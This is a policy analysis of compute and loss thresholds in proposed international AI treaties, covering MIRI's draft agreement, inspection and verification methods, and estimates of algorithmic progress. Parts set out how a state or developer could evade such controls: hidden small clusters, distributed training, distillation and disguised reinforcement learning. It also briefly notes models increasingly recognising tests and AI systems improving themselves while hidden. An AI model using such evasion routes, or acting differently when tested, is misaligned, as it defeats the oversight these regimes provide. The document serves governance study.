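The separate US compute limit for biology models shows how quickly a narrow limit can go wrong. Hooker found that one protein model already exceeded it by a factor of six without presenting a clearly greater risk than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the limit by keeping biological sequences just below half of the training data. The model would then be subject to the general limit, which was a thousand times higher.

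### MIRI's draft agreement

Proposed international agreements set lower compute thresholds than the laws do. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed several proposals and found thresholds starting at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. A law that requires companies to file reports can start with the few largest training runs, but a treaty meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model has to set its limit below the compute needed to build one, and nobody knows how much that is.

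The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in human extinction. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits:

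- Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without telling the coalition.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must declare the run beforehand, get approval and accept monitoring.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Nobody may train any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor.

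In the monitored band, the developer would show the coalition's technical staff all its code and data and an estimate of the training FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical staff could ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if they objected to what they found. They could also make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change any of the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the American and Chinese governments accepted it.

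The counting rules are stricter than those in any of the laws. "Training" covers every process that adjusts a model's weights, including reinforcement learning. Inspectors would count the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer would gain nothing by switching to numbers with fewer bits.

MIRI would rather limit ability directly, but it chose to limit training compute because testers can measure what a model can do only once it exists, when it may be too late to contain it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that developers can estimate compute before they start training, so they are less likely to cross the limit by accident. They would have no such warning under a limit on ability, because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

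The strict limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below the frontier. In 2025 a training run of that size cost around a million dollars, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded it. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. MIRI gives several reasons for going so low. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to build a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research unaided. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake hard. The best models also seemed close to some dangerous abilities already. Finally, an agreement would take a year or two to come into effect, and in that time better methods would get more out of the same amount of compute.

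This is a good argument if everyone faces the same danger, as they would if any superintelligence would escape its makers' control. A government that mainly fears its rival's lead will find it less persuasive. The draft lets people keep using existing models, so the freeze would preserve whatever gap existed when it began. Beijing could object to that, while Washington could object to losing America's technological lead, which Scher and colleagues themselves list among the drawbacks.

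The draft also instructs the parties to assume that anyone who trains beyond the limits without authorization is trying to build a superintelligence, and it permits targeted cyber or military action against such a project as a last resort. Preventive sabotage would then be triggered by crossing an agreed limit rather than by a guess about someone else's laboratory, which is an improvement as long as both sides measure compute the same way.

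#### Checking the figure of 730 days

MIRI set the cluster limit at 16 H100s partly because so few chips would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues get this figure by assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Because 8-bit arithmetic doubles the chips' peak speed, they would perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, as many as in 16-bit arithmetic at full utilisation, which no real run achieves. At a more ordinary 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the run would take five years. The right figure for a treaty to use is 730 days, because it is close to the fastest that a cheat could manage.

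By the same arithmetic, the limit on post-training looks easier to break. Sixteen H100s, which anyone could own without being monitored, would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days on MIRI's assumptions, or six months on the slower ones. That is a practical length of time for a small group with half a million dollars' worth of chips. The group could start from a powerful model whose weights are already public, so cheating this way seems more attractive than training a model from scratch.

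### A treaty that inspects before it stops anything

Scholefield and colleagues recommend what they call a conditional treaty. It also starts from a compute limit, but crossing the limit would bring on an examination and not a ban. They give no number and leave the choice to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. Above the line:

- public testers with access to the model's inner workings would evaluate it at intervals during development;
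- accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and its management of risk;
- the government responsible would have to pause development if the testers found an unacceptable risk.

The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones. Unlike some other proposals, this one does not exempt a joint international laboratory.

A conditional treaty would restrict AI development much less than MIRI's freeze, since a harmless model could go ahead at any size. However, Scholefield and colleagues expect that a country's institute may be able to do the most intrusive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so other countries would have to recognize its results. Britain and the United States have tested models together, but it is much harder to imagine the United States accepting a Chinese institute's assurance that a Chinese military model is safe, or China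 accepting an American institute's assurance about an American one. Under MIRI's draft, each power has an inspector in the building with the right to refuse. That is more intrusive, but neither side has to trust the other's judgement about what the model can do.

### How a rival could check a declared run

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. The inspecting state has to confirm that the declared training runs are what the host says they are, and that there are no undeclared runs in known or hidden data centres. The arrangement is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat needs to find only one weakness.

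Inspectors would begin with the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes visits where they match chip identifiers to a declared inventory and check activity logs. MIRI's draft would require each state to register its clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. To catch unregistered chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests recording custody along the supply chain and putting inspectors and cameras in the factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, so there are few factories to watch. But China is building its own supply chain, and the United States would need to get inspectors into that too.

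An enemy could also use a full register to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Scher and colleagues see this use of the register as an advantage, because parties could more easily disable the chips of a state that broke the agreement.

Once inspectors know what chips are present, they can measure the electricity the chips use. An H100, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. If the host declares a month-long run and the meter shows two months of heavy use, the host has to explain the extra month. The weak point is utilisation, because a host that claims its chips achieved 20% of peak speed when they really achieved 40% has hidden a second run as large as the declared one. Baker and colleagues list predicting the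 best achievable utilisation, and the power draw that goes with it, among the problems researchers still have to solve.

Workload records could close that gap. The host would save copies of the model at many points during training, along with the data and code used between them. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen intervals and check whether they got the same weights. Suppose the host divided a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 10,000 equal intervals and faked the records for a tenth of them. Inspectors who reran 30 intervals would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one fake. The reruns would take 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 300 H100s for a month. They could be done on a small cluster that both sides have examined and that outputs only whether the weights matched, so the host would not have to hand over its model.

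That calculation assumes that inspectors can easily recognize a false interval once they have picked it, and Baker and colleagues do not think that researchers have got that far. A host might construct data and code to make a false history pass the test. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks that could back each other up. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. States could use these three now, though it is unclear how well they would work. The technical layers could probably be defeated until much more research has been done. Until then, Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips, and want the chips switched off where even that is not enough.

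### What a hidden cluster could do

Finding unlisted data centres is the harder part of the problem. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate how easy it would be to find clusters of different sizes. The times below assume H100s at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Hidden H100s | How hard to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 29 days |
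| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 10 months | 80 years |
| 16 | Probably not reliable | 5 years | 500 years |

A limit of 10²⁶ is fairly easy to police, because breaking it within a year requires a cluster that intelligence services can probably find. A limit of 10²⁴ is harder to police, because a thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building could break it in a month and might escape notice. MIRI recognizes this but chose the lower limit because it considers staying clear of danger more important than ease of monitoring. It also concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. Baker and colleagues limited their study to thousands of chips running for months, so their relatively hopeful conclusion does not extend to the smallest clusters MIRI discusses.

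A state could also spread a training run over many small sites. Ten groups of 16 H100s would need about six months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP if they could work together without losing speed. They would lose some speed because connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a data centre, but engineers have been getting better at reducing the loss. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* treats this kind of training as a serious complication for any compute limit. MIRI's draft counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, wherever they are, but an inspector would still have to discover that they were networked.

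Whether a compute limit would protect a state worried about the AGI threshold depends mainly on how much a rival could gain from a training run small enough to hide. If the rival could gain very little, a limit of 10²⁶ operations with modest inspections would be enough, but if a hidden 1,000-chip cluster could produce a decisive advantage, no compute limit that states can verify today would be low enough.

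### Whether compute should decide anything by itself

Hooker's more basic objection is that no government has given a scientific reason for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number, and that none could. Researchers can predict fairly well how pretraining loss falls as compute rises, but they have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear. She also notes that small models keep outperforming large ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

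This example overstates the difference in compute because it compares parameter counts. Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Meta's run took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon's about 3.8 × 10²⁴. Meta's model, the better of the two, therefore used roughly a fifth of the compute, although it has about a twentieth of the parameters. That difference is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge a model's danger by its training compute.

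Inference creates another problem, because the extra computation that helps a finished model with hard problems does not count as training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can usually substitute for about 100 times the training compute. A model at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ might then perform like one trained with 10²⁶. The gain is limited, since a weak model cannot make good use of unlimited time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also explains why negotiators cannot simply add inference to the total. Whether a model exceeded the limit would then depend partly on how people use it, which an inspector at the training site cannot know.

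Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that moves each year, so that regulators examine the 5% to 10% of that year's models that score highest on an index of several measures. This would help a regulator with a fixed number of staff use their time well, but it would not help two rivals stop at any particular level of ability. If both doubled their models' abilities every year, regulators would examine the same share of models and neither rival would ever have to slow down.

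Heim and Koessler accept much of the criticism. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk because compute is only loosely related to loss, loss to ability, and ability to risk. But they think Hooker misunderstands the purpose of a compute limit, which should be a first filter that picks out the few models worth a closer look. Tests of ability should then decide what the developer must do. Compute suits this role because it is easy to measure and available early, and because a developer using a given set of methods cannot reduce it without getting a worse model. They also argue that cruder measures should have milder consequences. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly notes that if a registration rule catches a harmless model, the result is some unnecessary paperwork for the company.

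For domestic law, this dispute seems to me only partly misplaced, because a filter can miss models as well as catch too many, and this one would miss the small models Hooker discusses. Missing models is a worse problem in agreements between states.

A company that trains a model just under the compute limit usually wants to avoid paperwork, but a state might do it to hide the model its rival most needs to see.

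The second stage is also harder between states. A national regulator can order a company to hand over its model for testing, but a state can test a rival's model only if the rival agrees. The conditional treaty follows Heim and Koessler's design, so it depends on tests that neither side may want the other to run. MIRI's draft needs no second stage above 10²⁴ because it bans those runs on compute alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises against this because compute is too poor a proxy to settle whether a risky activity may go ahead. MIRI's answer is that a test of ability comes too late. Which side is right depends on whether testers could recognize a dangerous model partway through its training, while inspectors could still stop the run.

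Even a compute limit used only as a filter has to be updated. About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 165 by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10²⁶. Inspectors with that many models to examine would join the companies in asking for a higher limit, while better training methods would be a reason to lower it.

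## How better algorithms and data weaken a compute limit, and how to correct for it

A compute limit caps the operations in a training run, but engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation. Effective compute combines the two. If *C* is the training compute, *g* is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves each year, and *t* is the number of years since a reference date, then

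$$C_{\text{eff}} = C \times g^{t}.$$

If efficiency improves threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years after the reference date would produce about as good a model as a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have produced on that date. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a fixed limit allows models that would have needed ten times as much compute on the reference date after 1/log₁₀ *g* years, which is 2.1 years for threefold growth and one year for tenfold growth.

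Governments could lower the limit for declared runs to make up for this, but hidden chips would still become more useful. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. If efficiency tripled each year, 111 chips could train an equally able model in the same time after two years. If it rose tenfold each year, ten chips could, and MIRI's draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects control through compute to become infeasible if progress continues until a single consumer chip can train a dangerous model. He also rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

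### Estimating the yearly gain

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula for *L*, a model's average error in predicting standard collections of text:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-r_N (Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-r_D (Y-Y_0)}$$

*N* and *D* are parameters and training tokens, *Y* is the year, and the other letters are constants. A year of progress lowers the error as much as a certain increase in parameters and training tokens would, and that increase can be converted into compute. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes *g* about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

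This figure covers only pretraining up to 2023, and it assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods in any given year. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since called that assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If the laboratories with the most compute also had the best methods, the fit could easily attribute gains from one to the other. Ho reports a critic's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

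A newer estimate uses benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models into a single ability score for each model. They then looked at families of models that a developer had built with the same methods and data, so that only the compute differed. Within a family,

$$\text{score} = k \ln C + b.$$

The slope *k* measures how much ability rises with extra compute, and *b* rises when methods improve. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain *g* is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. The weak point of this estimate is *k*, since Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 alone gives twentyfold. When the slope is flatter, more of the improvement must come from better methods. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.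 The calculation also assumes that a new method helps equally at every scale, which the researchers did not have enough data to test.

Better algorithms probably save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small networks of two designs: the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the LSTM, which preceded it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, they could account for a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The change of design contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between parameters and training text a factor of 3.7, and everything else they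 counted a factor of only 2.6. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be just twentyfold.

This was a controlled experiment, so it is better evidence of what causes the gains than a statistical fit to published models. It is weak evidence about the frontier, though, because the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the 2023 figure extrapolates their trend by a factor of about 100,000.

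Training data matters at least as much as design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text improved models as much as using 12.0 times the compute would, and the newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they equal a gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed.

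Patel and Han could test only public methods, at a scale 100,000 times below MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. They suspect that carefully filtering text helps small models most, since a large model has room to learn from poor text as well. They also think better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, which a test at a fixed small scale cannot detect. Even so, a treaty that restricted algorithms and ignored data would probably miss much of the problem.

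MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher estimates than these. It takes an ability level that some model has already reached and tracks the least compute that any later model needed to match it, with post-training included. It estimates that from 2023 to 2025 the compute needed fell 16-fold a year using the median across ability levels, or 60-fold using a weighted average. In the discussion under the LessWrong version, the author preferred the median because a few unusual models, such as xAI's Grok 3, pull up the average.

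| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Time for a limit to lose a factor of ten | Limit after three years that matches 10²⁴ today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public data and recipes, small runs | 1.9 | 3.6 years | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1 | 3.1 years | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 2.3 years | 5 × 10²² |
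| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores of leading models | 6 | 1.3 years | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's best guess for all training | 10 | 1 year | 10²¹ |
| MIRI | Matching an ability that already exists | 16 to 60 | 7 to 10 months | 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²⁰ |

Ho puts an 80% interval of 2 to 50 around his tenfold guess, so the table's figures are better read as rough estimates than as precise, competing answers. Some of the disagreement is about whether to measure progress in matching existing models or progress at the frontier. Catching up is faster because developers already know that it can be done, and often how, whereas those at the frontier have to find out. If a compute limit is set below today's best models, as MIRI's is, the faster catch-up rate applies, because the abilities the limit is meant to prevent already exist. The slower frontier rate matters more for a limit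 set above any existing model.

Falling prices don't measure the fall in training compute, although people often quote them as evidence of algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports how fast the price of a fixed score on a graduate-level science test has fallen for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Cheaper hardware accounts for about 1.3-fold a year and better algorithms for 3.2-fold. The second figure is close to the threefold fall in training compute, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the two side by side. But it describes the cost of running a model, which can fall while the cost of training rises. Suppose a developer replaces a model of 100 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, with an equally good one of 20 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion. Running the new model takes a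 fifth of the computation, but training compute rises by half, from 1.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so an inspector who adjusted the limit to follow prices would have moved it in the wrong direction.

### Gains that the training total misses

A treaty can count the operations that go into reinforcement learning, but nobody outside the companies has enough data to say how fast it is becoming more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work at length on a problem before answering, was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If a similar step came just after governments had agreed to lower their limit threefold a year, the schedule would immediately be about two years behind. The count could also be too low, because much of the arithmetic in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts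 at tasks. From outside, this looks a lot like ordinary inference, so a host could log it as work for customers.

Inference compute can weaken a limit on training compute even when training is counted perfectly. How much it helps someone evade the limit depends on how many problems they need to solve. Take a model with 37 billion active parameters that normally writes 1,000 tokens to answer a question. If it writes 1,000 times as many, each answer takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation, which is generous for this kind of work, would need 12 seconds for one answer and more than four months for a million. A small hidden cluster could therefore run this much reasoning on a few weapon designs but not across a large research programme. Barnett similarly argues that if dangerous amounts of inference need a lot of chips, they may be possible only on large clusters that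 inspectors already watch. That protection weakens as models need less compute to run.

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student's training total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. If that ratio held for current models, which is far from certain, a teacher trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could produce a student just under MIRI's limit. Many teachers would be available, since the draft leaves existing models in use.

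Since early 2025, American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. Companies commonly use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

A treaty could add the teacher model's compute to the student model's total. The United States would probably like this rule, and China might see it as a way to protect the American lead. Inspectors would also have to find out where the training text came from, which is difficult because AI has already written so much of the text on the internet.

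Followers catch up quickly, whether through distillation or by other means. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that developers who work in the open are perhaps several months behind the frontier. These lags don't directly measure *g*, because the followers have been buying more chips as well as improving their methods. They do suggest that a limit that stopped only the leader would provide less than a year of safety before its rivals caught up.

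### Whether compute still picks out the leaders

A defender of compute limits can reply that better methods help every developer, including those with the most chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, by multiplying yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better chips, 2.5-fold from higher spending and threefold from efficiency. A limit that froze training compute would leave only the threefold gain from efficiency, so effective compute at the frontier would take about two years to grow as much as it now grows in one.

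The best evidence for this view comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which compared 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. The compute behind the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold, while the methods that all developers shared became only 7.5 times as efficient. On these figures, a state would need a great deal of compute to stay in front for long, and an inspector could find the leaders by looking only at the largest training runs.

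Below the frontier, however, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold among large developers, from about 10²³ to a few times 10²¹ FLOP, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. That range is entirely below MIRI's limit. Even within the same company, models near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much out of their compute as those near the bottom.

Gundlach and colleagues found small gains at small scale and Mertens and colleagues found enormous ones, but the two groups measured different things. Gundlach's team measured how well a network predicts text and did not test improvements in data. Mertens and colleagues used test scores, which also reflect better data, post-training and distillation. A government that worries about what a small model can do should give more weight to the test scores.

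If some new methods help only in large runs, a compute limit also blocks part of the gain from new methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which better algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough compute to use them. The formula *C* × *g*^*t* would then overstate how fast a limit weakens, though the unused methods would be available to anyone who broke the limit.

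How useful a compute limit remains depends on what the states fear. A state that fears falling irreversibly behind wants to know who is ahead, and compute was a good guide to that up to early 2025. Ho notes that abilities kept improving after that without much growth in training compute, so compute may be a worse guide now. Knowing who is ahead does little to reassure a state that fears any sufficiently able AI, whoever builds it, because any fixed limit will eventually allow enough compute to build one.

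### Lowering the limit on a schedule

The simplest remedy is for the parties to agree in advance that the limit will fall by a fixed factor each year. With a factor of three, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would drop to 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 3.7 × 10²² after three. Inspectors would check declared runs as before, so neither side would have to reveal anything new. The leading state also could not delay each revision, as it could if every change needed a new agreement.

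The schedule can easily be wrong. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, developers could train models with 37 times the intended effective compute after three years. If it only doubled each year, the limit would by then be more than three times stricter than necessary and would block useful work. Developers would also have a reason to rush their largest training runs through before each cut.

A lower limit is also easier to reach with a hidden cluster. On MIRI's assumptions, sixteen H100s need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but they would reach the reduced limit of 3.7 × 10²² in 27 days. To keep the time at 730 days, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from sixteen chips to about half of one. Inspectors would then have to look for single chips, which nobody knows how to do across a whole country.

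### Writing the limit in effective compute

The parties could instead limit effective compute, which is the compute used multiplied by the measured efficiency of the developer's methods. Before a large run, engineers would train one small model with the new recipe and another with an agreed reference recipe. If the new recipe reached the same performance with a quarter of the compute, its efficiency factor would be four. A planned run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would then count as 2 × 10²⁴ and exceed a limit of 10²⁴.

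This would catch improvements in data as well as in algorithms, and it would not depend on anyone's forecast of *g*. But a method that works better at scale might show a fourfold gain in a small test and a twelvefold gain in the full run. The result depends just as much on the choice of reference. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of modern models appears to gain 63% a year when measured against an LSTM and nothing when measured against an ordinary transformer. Over five years, one state could honestly report an elevenfold gain and its rival none. This is the Nevada problem again, but here the two sides could agree on a reference recipe before they sign.

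A rival checking the result would have to confirm that the tested recipe was the one used in the real run, since a state could submit an inefficient version for testing and keep the good one for later. Inspectors could rerun both recipes on a sealed cluster that released only the efficiency factor. But an adversary would still learn from that number how good the host's methods are, which companies guard closely. Inspectors would also need to test each model separately, because Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread within companies.

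### Resetting the limit after tests

A third option is for the parties to regularly test what models trained just under the limit can do, instead of relying on the efficiency factor, and lower the limit if scores have risen too far. Scher and colleagues propose something similar in MIRI's draft, where tests of models in the monitored band would help the technical body adjust its thresholds.

Tests would detect gains from reinforcement learning and distillation, which a schedule or a small pretraining test would probably miss, but the results would come late. If the parties review a limit once a year, it can become too loose by a factor of three between reviews if efficiency grows threefold a year, and by a factor of ten if it grows tenfold, so they would need to set it that much lower at the start. More frequent reviews would shorten the delay but raise the risk of acting on noise. When Ho,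 Denain and colleagues ran their method for detecting sudden accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time.

The two states could start with open-weight models, because each can download the same model and test it on its own premises without exposing secrets. They would still need to trust the developer's figure for training compute. Tests of public models would also show nothing about a method that one side had kept secret, which is what a rival worries about most.

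### Restricting research and permitting only older methods

MIRI would try to stop efficiency from growing. Its draft bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Medical, scientific and other specialised applications would remain legal. Inspectors would also compare the training code of monitored runs with the approved list of techniques, for the same purpose.

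If the scheme's list keeps every large run to old methods, *g* is one, so effective compute equals training compute and nobody has to estimate *g*. The list also makes secret research less useful. Scher points out that a covert project would probably want to borrow a large monitored cluster for its final training run, where an inspector might recognise the new method in the code. Software could read the code instead and report only whether it broke the rules.

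Drawing up the list would be awkward because each side's laboratories have unpublished methods, which a state would have to either disclose to its rival for approval or give up. The list would also need to cover data, which Patel and Han found accounted for most of the recent gain. Scher considers data improvements hard to define and detect, and the methods for proving which data a model was trained on are not ready for use.

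Checking the wider ban would be harder still. Scher catalogues 28 possible measures, including interviews with researchers, rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors and inspections at short notice. It would help that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, and that most would obey the law. He guesses that effort on the banned research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level. At 10%, if progress fell in proportion, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 12%, and a compute limit would take 21 years to weaken by a factor of ten. The guess is speculative, and progress might well fall by less than effort, since those who carried on would be the most determined researchers.

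The compute limit would itself slow research if, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, engineers need large runs to discover which methods work at scale. But Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s, and MIRI's draft would leave twice that capacity unmonitored.

Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression, for surveillance or to suppress legitimate science. Foreign inspectors with access to researchers and their code could also pass what they learned to laboratories in their own countries. The approach also assumes that people do the research. If AI systems could do it unaided, there would be no researchers to recruit or interview, and a cluster running copies of such a system could keep improving its methods for as long as it stayed hidden.

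## Limiting how well a model predicts text

A limit on pretraining loss would not need correcting each time methods improve. Suppose two developers reach the same loss, one with 10²⁵ FLOP and the other, using better algorithms and data, with 2.5 × 10²⁴. A compute limit could restrict the first developer but not the second, whereas a loss limit would treat them the same. A loss limit also doesn't require an estimate of *g*, the yearly gain in efficiency, which published studies put between about 1.9 and 60. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies agree on loss limits, and published the losses of its own models to start the discussion.

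### How engineers calculate the loss

Before each token of a passage, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Engineers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If that was 50%, the error on this token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it was 20%, the error is 1.61. The loss is the average over the whole test text:

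$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

*T* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token *x_t* given all the tokens before it. The loss *L* is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Raising *e* to the power *L* gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. A loss of 0.91 means a perplexity of about 2.5, and a loss of 0.76 means about 2.1. People in this debate often say "perplexity" when they mean the loss. The test text must be "held out", meaning that the developer kept it out of the training data, because a model could otherwise score well by memorizing it.

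Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the case for judging AI models by how well they predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on an enormous amount of text. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because the better a program predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. A model that can predict the next line of a proof or a program has probably learned something about mathematics or programming. Researchers have also found that a model's loss, which measures its prediction error, is a better predictor of its performance on other tasks than its size or training compute.

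Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes an employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, speaking in a personal capacity. The employee said that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, so a limit based on loss is much better targeted than one based on compute alone.

### OpenAI's common limits

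Pachocki suggests that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. Each limit would come with a specific milestone that developers would have to reach before moving up to the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which has people or programs read the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. He expects today's auditing methods to work less well as models improve, and models to recognise tests more often. Davidmanheim (2026) reproduces the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

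OpenAI measured how well 13 of its models predicted a fixed sample of its own computer code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

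Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea in a post quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase. He called Pachocki's text the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and said he hoped the field could agree to common limits. Both men were addressing companies, and neither government has adopted the idea.

Pachocki himself named four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

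- Different developers' figures are hard to compare.
- A loss is not tied to any test that would tell people what to do about it.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows its floor.

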